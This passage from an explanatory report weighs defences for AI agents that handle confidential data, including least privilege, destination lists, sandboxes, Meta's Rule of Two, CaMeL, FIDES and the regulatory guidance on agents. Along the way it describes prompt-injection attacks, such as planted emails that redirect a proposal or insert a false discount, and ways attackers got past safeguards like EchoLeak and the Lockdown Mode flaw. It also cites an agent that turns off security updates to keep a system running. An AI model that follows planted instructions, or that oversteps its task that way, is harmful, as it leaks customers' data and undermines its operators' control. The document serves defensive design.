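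Asking less often may help with both problems. Users rejected 39% of the plans Anthropic's agent proposed but only 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans as unhelpful rather than dangerous, but they were at least reading them. For the renewal assistant, one approval before the email goes out makes more sense than fifteen during the research. The representative knows the customer and has a good chance of noticing a strange address or another company's price. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

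### The case for using them anyway

These safeguards have made attacks harder. The best current models resist at least 90% of PromptArmor's attacks, while some older or cheaper ones resist few. A well-known attack copied from the internet will usually fail against a well-trained model with a good filter. The safeguards also add little inconvenience or expense. Training adds no delay for the customer, the best filters rarely interrupt harmless work, and Anthropic no longer charges most of its coding agent's users for the automatic checker.

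Using several safeguards together should help further. If a model followed 5% of planted instructions, a filter missed 20% of them and a checker missed 17% of the resulting actions, only 0.17% of attacks would succeed, assuming the three fail independently. The real figure would probably be higher, because an email that reads like normal business correspondence could get past all three. However, when OpenAI's researchers added extra safeguards to their newly trained model, some made it both less secure and less capable.

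Developers disagree about how much risk is left. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's Cat Wu said in the summer of 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" on its coding agent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) contrasts this claim with the 11% of dangerous commands that the agent's checker still allowed. He accepts that the checker is better than constant approval requests, but doubts that it could stop an agent from following plausible setup instructions that install malicious software, because nothing about the request would look wrong. He prefers to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm if someone misled the agent.

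## Which protections hold when the model is fooled?

Some limits on an agent still work after an attacker has fooled its model, because ordinary software enforces them. If the mail system accepts only the customer's address, the renewal assistant can't email the contract to a stranger, however convincing the stranger's message was. The software applies the same rule to every outgoing email, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. For the same reason, it also blocks some legitimate work, and whether a company can use such a limit depends largely on how much work it blocks.

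### Narrow, short-lived access

The simplest protection is to keep data out of the agent's reach. Under least privilege, the company would give the renewal assistant credentials that open only one customer's contract documents and database record. An attacker who took over the assistant couldn't get the other 1,196 documents in the contract folder, because the storage service would reject the request.

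The company can also make credentials expire when the task should be finished. In the Drift thefts, attackers used stolen tokens for at least ten days. If the tokens had expired after an hour, the attackers would have had at most an hour of access, unless they had also stolen the longer-lived credential Drift used to obtain new tokens. The agent therefore shouldn't have access to that kind of credential.

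An agent can't leak data that it could never open. But this protection requires a service that supports fine-grained permissions and someone to set them for each task, which is practical for a contract folder but much harder for an inbox.

Least privilege also doesn't control what the assistant does with the data it is allowed to read. The assistant could still send this customer's price to a rival. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

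### Lists of permitted destinations

A destination list addresses that problem. The email tool rejects a message if any recipient isn't on its list of approved addresses. It doesn't examine the text, so paraphrasing or translating the contract doesn't help an attacker. For the renewal, the list could contain only the contacts in this customer's database record.

The guarantee covers only the channels that use the list. If the assistant can also load images or fetch web pages, those tools need lists too, and a permitted server must not pass data on to other servers. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list because a permitted Teams server did this. The assistant also must not be able to edit the list. If it could add contacts to the customer record, an attacker could have it add an address and then send the contract there.

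A list of approved destinations doesn't stop an agent from sending an approved recipient information they shouldn't see. An assistant with access to several customers' contracts could put one customer's price in another's proposal and email it to an approved address. Giving the assistant access to only the relevant customer's contract would prevent that mistake, so the two protections work better together.

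### Isolated execution

Agents that write programs or browse the web can run in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and no saved logins. Other software controls whether anything inside can connect to the network. If the sandbox has no flaws, malicious code can damage or steal only what is inside it.

The Muse and Copilot attacks both broke that assumption, so a company should keep credentials and checks on outgoing data on a separate machine.

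Isolation suits a coding agent that works on a copy of a project. It is less useful for the renewal assistant, which needs the contract and the customer's mail to do its job. A sandbox would protect the rest of the company's systems, but the assistant would still have access to the confidential price.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, offers a way to decide which of these limits an agent needs. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

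- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers actions that don't send data out, such as emptying an inbox. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable way to check them.

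The renewal assistant has all three. Taking away its private data would make it useless. The company could let it read mail only from trusted senders, but the customer is an outsider whose emails may mention the discount. Restricting what it sends is the most practical choice. In Meta's email example, the agent may write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a task. It might research the customer's industry on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens any internal system. It must not regain that ability later in the task, because text from the web stays in its context and could influence later actions.

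Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Cyberhaven's publishing agents worked from internal documents, with no attacker involved. A version of those agents with only the second and third properties would therefore have satisfied the rule and could still have published the board papers.

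### A planner that can't read and a reader that can't act

The protections described so far limit the damage after an attacker has redirected an agent. Another approach keeps the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools, while a reader with no tools processes all untrusted content so that the planner never receives it.

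The planner and the reader exchange references instead of text. Suppose the representative asks for a summary of the customer's latest email. The planner tells the software to fetch the email, have the reader summarise it, and display the result. The software stores the summary under a label, and the planner uses the label without receiving the summary itself. A command in the email can affect the summary, but it can't make the planner take an extra step.

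This leaves a gap. When the reader extracts the purchasing manager's address from an email for the planner, planted text could make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner would then carry out every step the representative wanted, but send the proposal to the attacker.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues identified that gap in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and designed CaMeL to close it. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which would handle the renewal as follows:

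1. The planner reads the representative's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the contract, searches the mail, asks the reader for any promised discount, drafts the proposal and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from an email, the interpreter gives the email to the reader. The reader returns a value in a fixed format, such as a percentage.
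4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the company's policy for that tool. The policy is a piece of code that examines the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

An address that the reader found in an email would carry a tag identifying the email as its source. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter would either block the message or ask the representative to approve it.

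This design also helps privacy because the planner's supplier receives the request but none of the documents. A company could use a powerful outside model as the planner and run a smaller reader on its own computers, so the contract would never pass through the chain of model providers that Dragos tested.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's basic guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of steps the agent could take. Outside text can influence which planned branch the program follows, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL's policies protect the values used in each step. These protections assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, that the tags and policies are right, and that the interpreter has no faults.

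Agents finish fewer tasks with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which a lead agent divided among four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL.

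Most of CaMeL's failures occurred because its planner had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected reference to a second contract can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner anticipated the possibility.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, and such details can matter a lot. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planner writes code to handle the results before it sees them.

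### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, so it can respond to what it finds. It relies on information-flow control, which means labelling data by source and secrecy and blocking actions that would send it where its labels forbid. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If a message draws on n sources with permitted readers R₁ to Rₙ, the people who may read the message are

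R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

which means only those who appear on every list. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two kinds of rule use these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. The second allows the agent to send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it. A company can apply either rule or both to a given tool.

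If the planner read one outside email, its whole context would become untrusted and the first rule would block most later actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the planner, which can pass them to a separate reader model. The planner can open a hidden result when necessary, but it can then no longer take actions that require a trusted context.

FIDES can also restrict the reader's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. A policy may let the planner see such an answer and keep acting, because the answer contains too little information to carry an attacker's instructions. An attacker could still trick the reader into giving the wrong answer.

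The secrecy guarantee covers only direct flows of information. Confidential text can't go to someone its label excludes, but outsiders may still infer secrets from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant visited a supplier's public website only when a customer's discount exceeded 20%, the site's owner could learn something about the discount from the visit. Costa and colleagues accepted this risk because preventing it would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

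On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. Against FIDES, none succeeded with its policies on and 21 succeeded with them off. Hiding text from the planner did not stop every attack by itself, because the planner could still open it.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
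| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. Across all the tasks, FIDES completed about 52%, compared with 82% for the unprotected agent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and some failures occurred because it did not use hidden results correctly. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

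*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, while the benchmark lets the unprotected agent act freely. FIDES has to ask only when an action would break a policy. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%. A version called Prudentia, which tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account, completed 59.1%.

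The argument is persuasive for a company that would otherwise require those approvals, but less so for one that lets its agents act without asking. Fewer requests should also reduce the approval fatigue seen among users of Anthropic's coding agent. Several of the researchers also developed FIDES.

### Rahman and Kim's comparison

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim tested several kinds of defence on the same agent. The agent held a fake secret and read a web page written to make it send the secret to an unapproved address. One defence, channel separation, gives the model the web page through an input marked as untrusted.

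| Defence | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Channel separation | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Closed destination list | 0% |
| Planner-reader split | 0% |

SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, stopped all 20 attempts at a standard injection but failed against attacks that presented the leak as a routine part of the work. The protection from the destination list and the split did not depend on how the attacker presented the request.

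The two zeros follow from the designs. A list that rejects every unapproved address can't let a secret reach one, and a reader that never receives the secret can't reveal it. A planner that holds a secret can still mishandle it, and Rahman and Kim mention one leak in 100 trials on the planner's side, which their table leaves out.

The other three figures are less reliable. Each comes from a single run with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a handful of attack texts, which is too little evidence to conclude that channel separation is worse than no defence. The agent also took only one step. The split preserved 90% of normal performance, or nine acceptable summaries out of ten, but the agent could plan this task without reading the page. Rahman and Kim tested only the basic split, without CaMeL's tags and policies.

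### The renewal with labels

Suppose the representative asks the assistant to prepare the renewal, include any discount the company has promised, and send the proposal to the purchasing manager listed in the customer database. The company uses a planner and a reader, and labels its data like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The representative's request | Yes | Sales staff and this customer |
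| This customer's contract | Yes | Sales staff and this customer |
| The purchasing manager's address in the database | Yes | Sales staff and this customer |
| Another customer's contract | Yes | Sales staff and that other customer |
| An email from this customer | No | The representative and this customer |
| A colleague's email about a promised 22% discount | Yes | The representative and the colleague |
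| A stranger's email | No | The representative and the stranger |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the customer's lawyers may have written parts of the contract, but the company trusts it here because its own staff checked it before signing.

The assistant may send an email only if trusted data determined both the decision to send it and the address. Every recipient must also be allowed to read everything that went into the message.

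| Attempted action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a proposal based on the contract to the purchasing manager | Allowed | The address is trusted, and the customer may read the contract |
| Send a copy to an address in the stranger's email | Blocked | The address is untrusted, and the stranger may not read the contract |
| Justify the price by quoting another customer's contract | Blocked | This customer may not read it |
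| Include the 22% discount from the colleague's email | Refused unless the representative approves | The customer may not read that email |
| Copy in the customer's new lawyer, as the customer asked by email | Refused unless the representative approves | The address is untrusted |

The blocked quotation would have been an accident, with no attacker involved. Labels can catch this kind of mistake because they restrict where the price may go, regardless of why the assistant included it.

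The main drawback is the refused discount. The representative explicitly asked for it, and the customer is entitled to it, but the software can't identify one number in an internal email as fit to share. The representative can approve that message after reading it. A general rule that internal emails may go to customers would be more convenient, but it would also release the colleague's opinion of the finance director.

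Labels can also spread further than the company would like. If the mail search returned the stranger's email along with the customer's and the reader used both to write the proposal, the customer would no longer be allowed to see the result. A stranger could then delay a renewal by sending an email that mentions the customer. Searching only for messages from the customer and colleagues would avoid this.

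These rules still let through one attack described earlier. If an email from the customer's account falsely claims that a manager promised a 30% discount, the reader may put that figure in the proposal. The proposal then goes out because the address is trusted and the customer is allowed to read its own email. The company could require every price to come from trusted data, but it would then have to approve genuine discounts that appear only in the customer's email.

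### Tasks these designs can't handle

Some agents can't do their work if they are limited to a closed list of destinations. A support agent has to answer people who have never written before, and a research agent has to visit websites that nobody listed in advance. Labels can still stop such agents from sending out confidential data.

In other tasks, an outsider's text has to determine what the agent does next. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that splitting the planner from the reader is no solution when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. If the customer emails a list of changes to make to its account, someone at the company has to decide whether the assistant may act on the list.

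Prudentia lets the user approve the email once, and the agent can then carry out everything on the list. If the list has ten items, this saves nine approvals. But it makes the whole email trusted, including any instruction the representative overlooked.

These refusals are part of how the protection works. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. But companies often buy agents for their ability to handle tasks nobody planned for.

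### The work of writing policies

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers list this as a limitation, along with the risk that users will tire of approval requests. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

A policy may also be hard to express. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens and has no natural way to state a rule about the whole task. A policy that examined each database entry separately would accept two 11% discounts in place of one larger discount that needs a manager's approval. A rule that the assistant must eventually close every request it opens is even harder to express, because no single call breaks it.

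Checking calls one at a time can also waste work. The assistant could spend half an hour preparing a proposal before the interpreter refused to send it. CaMeLoT examines the planner's program before anything runs and asks for a new plan if any path through the program would break a rule. Rules that depend on actual values, such as the address in a particular email, still have to be checked while the program runs, because those values aren't visible in the program itself.

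### Gaps between the design and the software

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for several that work together. Suppose a lead agent's reader summarises an email from an outsider, and the lead agent puts the summary into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treats those instructions as coming from its user, so it now trusts the outsider's text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found this in a version of AgentDojo that divides tasks among several agents. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average across five models. Giving each agent its own CaMeL cut that to 0.2%, and every attack that still worked crossed from one agent to another in this way. None succeeded after the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data separately. The attacks were fairly weak, since none worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

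The code that enforces a guarantee can also have faults. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. If untrusted data makes the program skip a step, a value that the step would have changed may keep its trusted tag. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode setting limits outbound requests, but *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a flaw in another part of the application let data get around those limits until OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026.

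Engineers can correct such faults once someone finds them, but a company can't assume that a product has the guarantee proved for its design.

### What companies can buy

The simpler protections are already in commercial products. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which customers have to turn on. OpenAI also lets administrators restrict which SharePoint sites ChatGPT can use. Microsoft 365 Copilot limits which servers can supply images and runs generated code in isolation, though researchers have got around both protections. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat can read without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

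Researchers have published code for CaMeL and FIDES, so a company with skilled engineers could build on either. It is unclear whether any widely sold office assistant uses CaMeL, FIDES or a full planner-reader split. A buyer could ask the vendor whether the model that chooses actions ever reads incoming mail, and which software checks the recipient before a message is sent.

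## Is it worth giving agents sensitive data today?

The controls that best protect the renewal assistant also make it less useful, so a company has to decide how much risk to accept in return for the assistant's work. On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the Australian Signals Directorate, advised using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Following that advice would rule out the contract renewal and much of the other work that companies most want to give agents.

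### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies sort the risks into five categories but organize their advice by stage, from design to operation. The last column below therefore matches each category with a relevant recommendation.

| Risk category | Example of what can go wrong | A relevant recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An email assistant can write to any inbox, not just its user's | Issue credentials that expire when the job is done |
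| Design and configuration | The agent checks a permission once at start-up and relies on the old answer | Check every request when it happens |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts | Write explicit "do-not-do" rules |
| Structural | One agent invents a fact, and other agents accept it as true | Separate agents by function and control what they hand over |
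| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one made the error | Keep unified logs and decide in advance who is responsible |

A person should approve actions that could do serious harm if they are wrong, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask. The company should also be able to restore an earlier version of the agent that behaved well.

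Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Reversibility is a good test for some of the renewal assistant's actions, since the representative can throw away a bad draft and an administrator can restore a customer record from a backup. But nobody can undo the disclosure of a price to a competitor. Protecting confidential data therefore depends almost entirely on containment, which means limiting what the agent can open and where it can send the data.

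The agencies also ask organisations to consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process. If most renewals use standard terms, a conventional program could fill in a template from the customer database, so no model would need to read anyone's mail.

The guidance's headline advice is stricter than its detailed recommendations. The agencies recommend short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and several layers of approval for high-stakes ones, but a company that kept to low-risk tasks would rarely need either. They may include these controls because they expect many organisations to go further than they advise. They acknowledge in the introduction that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and increasing access in phases, but they don't say what evidence would justify moving on to sensitive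 tasks.

### What the law already requires

The agencies' guidance isn't binding, but data-protection law is, and it applies to agents as it does to other software. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, a company needs a specific purpose for using personal data and may use only what that purpose requires. Its security must suit the risk. After discovering a breach, it has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That deadline is tight for a company whose logs show only that the representative's account sent a message.

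This makes broad access for the renewal assistant hard to defend, though it doesn't rule out the assistant itself. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. Its signs of a poorly implemented agent include connections to databases that the task doesn't need and the lack of a clear purpose. An assistant that can open 2,000 customer records to renew one contract comes close to this. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the report is not formal ICO guidance. But the report's central message, that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, restates existing law. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying in October that an agent's autonomy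 "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

Some lawyers argue that agents undermine privacy law's basic assumptions about consent and fixed purposes (Minssen et al., *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*). An agent chooses which documents to read as it works, so a company may be tempted to declare a purpose as broad as "sales support" to cover whatever the agent does. The ICO lists overly broad purposes as one of the new risks. The conflict with privacy law is serious for a personal assistant that does anything its owner asks. It is much milder for the renewal assistant, because the company can state the purpose as preparing one customer's renewal and limit access to what that requires.

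The newest statement from a regulator comes from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, warns that connecting an agent to private messages also exposes the other people in those conversations, who probably don't know the agent exists. In the renewal, these are the customer's employees who have written to the representative.

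Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents obtained. The Data Protection Commission told them that this would break the GDPR, and they have promised not to do it. The Commission has not ruled on whether a company may connect an agent to a mailbox, and it is still assessing other issues with agents. A business should therefore not read the Commission's statement about training as permitting or banning such connections.

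Data-protection law also leaves a gap in the running example, because it protects people, not companies. The purchasing manager's name and email address are personal data, but the price the customer's company pays usually isn't. If the assistant sent that price to a rival, the customer would have to rely mainly on the confidentiality clause in its contract and on trade-secret law.

### Bank supervision and unfinished standards

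The US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, takes a different approach from the security agencies. OCC (2026), a framework for its examiners, discusses using agents for credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, all of which involve sensitive data. It suggests that controls become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, rather than telling banks to avoid such work. The wording is mostly "could" and "may", so this isn't a rule, but banks will take an interest in what their examiners look for.

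The OCC bases the level of risk on consequences and human oversight, not on how advanced the technology is. It says a simple agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is a sensible way to rank threats to integrity, such as false payments, but it is less reliable for confidentiality, because an assistant that only writes drafts can still leak a price through a web search or an image in its answer.

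Both approaches have official US support, because two of the six security agencies are American. A bank that strictly followed the security agencies' advice would not use an agent for credit decisions, yet its examiners have a framework for assessing that use. The approaches probably differ because security agencies focus on attacks and have little reason to count the benefits, while bank supervisors oversee businesses that make money by taking risks.

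NIST's standards are voluntary for private companies, though customers and auditors often ask about them, and much of its work on agents is unfinished. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes a plan to adapt the security controls that US federal agencies use to cover AI, including autonomous agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October 2026, is the second part of a series on how agents should identify themselves and get authorisation. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so those standards are even further off.

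The UK is at a similar stage. The ICO asked for evidence about agents by 20 November 2026, and the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The topics include security, logging and who counts as the controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how an organisation uses personal data. The ICO also asked businesses that deploy agents about keeping users' sessions apart and about logs that reveal tampering (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). These questions are not yet requirements, but a company that buys an agent with neither feature may have to replace it.

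### What has anyone measured?

A vendor that describes a finished proposal by the end of the day is only promising that result. The best measurements of how much AI helps come from programming, where software records nearly everything people do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that they didn't meet the target with careless work. But they could still have met it by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

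Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, 2026). Writing code is one step among several, so when it speeds up, work can pile up at the next one. The same could happen in sales. If a manager still takes two days to approve each discount, an assistant that drafts the proposal in ten minutes instead of three hours won't get it to the customer much sooner.

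*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) also provides good evidence from customer service, though for an older kind of tool. It studied 5,172 support workers at a company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less experienced ones became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. A person decided what to send, so at least some of the benefit is available without letting a model act by itself.

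The OCC's framework opens by listing ways AI can help banks, including faster service, better fraud detection and lower costs, without giving figures for any of them. A regulator has less reason than a vendor to exaggerate, but these are still only possible benefits.

None of these studies compares an agent that has confidential data with the same agent without it, which is the comparison a company needs. A coding agent mainly needs code. For a sales assistant that already has the contract folder, adding the inbox might provide most of its usefulness or very little. A company can find out by running both versions for a month.

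### The argument for waiting

A company that waits loses a year or two of benefits, which may be modest on the evidence so far, and gets a safer product. Models have become safer quickly, as PromptArmor's results for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 showed. The company can also choose a product after the standards exist, instead of guessing what they will require.

A company that takes this position could wait indefinitely, because the agencies don't define when standards will count as mature, and prompt injection may never have a complete solution. It would do better to set a condition that a product could meet. For example, it might wait until its vendor's email tool can restrict recipients to the contacts in a customer's record and the software enforces that restriction without relying on the model.

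Waiting also assumes that employees will wait too.

### The argument for adopting now

People who favour fast adoption say that employees will use agents whatever the company decides. JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* describes the Spanish data-protection authority's concern about "BYOAgentic", in which users set up their own agents without adequate oversight. A representative with a renewal due on Friday can give a personal assistant access to the data it needs in a few minutes. The company would then lack the supplier contract, the logs and the central way to revoke access that it has with an approved agent.

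This is a strong argument for offering staff an approved tool, but a weaker one for offering them an agent with wide access. Most of the exposures in the BlackFog survey involved approved tools, so approval by itself doesn't keep data safe. If staff use personal tools for convenience, an approved tool that can draft from the right contract may be enough to stop them, even if it can't search the whole inbox.

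The other argument for giving agents sensitive data now is that rivals who do so will get ahead. That depends on how large the benefits are, and the measured gains in finished work are much smaller than the gains in activity. A competitor that drafts proposals three times as fast doesn't necessarily win more customers. It may well learn things that a late adopter has to learn in a hurry, such as which documents the agent needs, but it could learn most of them with a narrow agent.

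### Adopting in steps

The agencies recommend "graduated autonomy", in which the agent gets more independence as people come to understand it. For the renewal assistant, the steps might look like this:

1. The assistant drafts from one customer's contract and database record. It has no access to mail and can't send anything.
2. It can also search messages from this customer and from colleagues. The representative still sends the proposal.
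3. It can send the proposal to contacts in the customer's record after the representative has approved the actual message.

Much of the time saved probably comes from the first two steps, because drafting takes far longer than pressing "send". The second step also adds most of the exposure to attack, because it is the first in which the assistant reads outsiders' emails. At each step, the company should weigh the time saved against the new access and be willing to go back a step.

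Companies seldom take back access they have given an agent, and the company in the agencies' procurement example never did. At every step someone wants to expand the access, and usually nobody is responsible for arguing that it should be reduced. An expiry date on each new permission would help, because the access would end unless somebody made a case for keeping it.

A quiet trial also proves less than it appears to. If an agent completes n tasks without a leak, and the tasks resemble future ones, then with 95% confidence the true leak rate is below roughly

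3 / n

After 300 renewals without a leak, the leak rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a company that handles 5,000 renewals a year would expect about 50 leaks. The trial provides even less evidence about attacks, unless the company sends the assistant harmless test attacks.

### A worked decision

The figures in this example are invented. A software supplier has 40 sales representatives, and an assistant with broad access would save each of them 100 hours a year. At €60 an hour, the total time saved is worth €240,000 a year. Licences, set-up and checking cost €40,000 a year.

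With narrow access, the assistant can open only the relevant customer's documents and write only to that customer. Some tasks fail and others wait for approval, so the assistant saves a quarter less time. It also costs more to run, because someone has to maintain the permissions. But the supplier assumes that a serious breach is half as likely and would cost a tenth as much, because it would expose much less data.

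The expected net benefit is

B − C − pL

where B is the value of the time saved, C is the running cost, p is the chance of a serious breach in a year and L is what the breach would cost the supplier.

| Per year | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved (B) | €240,000 | €180,000 |
| Running cost (C) | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Chance of a serious breach (p) | 4% | 2% |
| Cost of a breach (L) | €3,000,000 | €300,000 |
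| Expected breach cost (pL) | €120,000 | €6,000 |
| Expected net benefit | €80,000 | €114,000 |

By this estimate, narrow access is the better choice, although it saves less time. But the 4% is an assumption, because neither attack tests nor incident reports give a yearly rate for one company. The true chance could easily be a tenth as high or several times higher.

| Chance of a breach with broad access | Net benefit, broad access | Net benefit, narrow access |
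|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | €188,000 | €119,400 |
| 4% | €80,000 | €114,000 |
| 20% | −€400,000 | €90,000 |

Broad access is the better choice if its chance of a breach is below about 2.8% a year, and it is worse than having no agent if that chance is above about 6.7%. Reasonable people could disagree about which side of either threshold the true chance falls on. With narrow access, the result changes by less than €30,000 across the whole table, so the supplier can make a reasonable decision without knowing the probability.

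Most of that stability comes from the lower cost of a breach. If narrow access made a breach a tenth as expensive but no less likely, the expected breach cost would be €12,000 instead of €6,000, and narrow access would still be the better choice at 4%. This is encouraging because a company can count the records an agent can open but can only guess how often criminals will try to reach them.

Average losses also don't show how much a company could lose in a bad year. At 4% a year, broad access carries about an 18% chance of at least one serious breach in five years. A large company could absorb a €3 million loss, but a small one might go bankrupt, so it has reason to prefer narrow access even if it believes the chance is below 2.8%.

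Once access is narrow, the decision depends on the benefit. Even if the representatives save the hours, the narrow assistant stops paying for itself if the share of that time that produces anything useful falls to a little over a third. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the rise in releases was a sixth of the largest rise in coding activity. That ratio is a crude guide to another kind of work, but if a similar ratio applied here, neither version of the assistant would be worth buying, even without considering security.

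Whether an agent is worth using also depends on the alternative. If a template program could save half as much time as the broad assistant and cost €20,000 a year, it would be worth €100,000 with almost no added risk. The narrow agent would then be worth only €14,000 more than the template, and a small error in any of the estimates would make the template the better choice.

The result would be different for a different job. An agent that can approve payments has a higher L, and narrow reading rights do little to reduce it, so the agencies' advice to wait is much more persuasive there. For an assistant that drafts from one contract and leaves the sending to a person, the case for adopting now is good if the time savings are real. Inbox access is the hardest part to judge because it provides information the proposal may need but also lets strangers reach the agent.

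### Who bears the loss

The €3 million covers only the supplier's own costs, such as the investigation, compensation and lost business. Its customers could lose money too. A rival that learned what a customer pays for software could use this when bidding against it, and the customer might never find out why it lost the contract.

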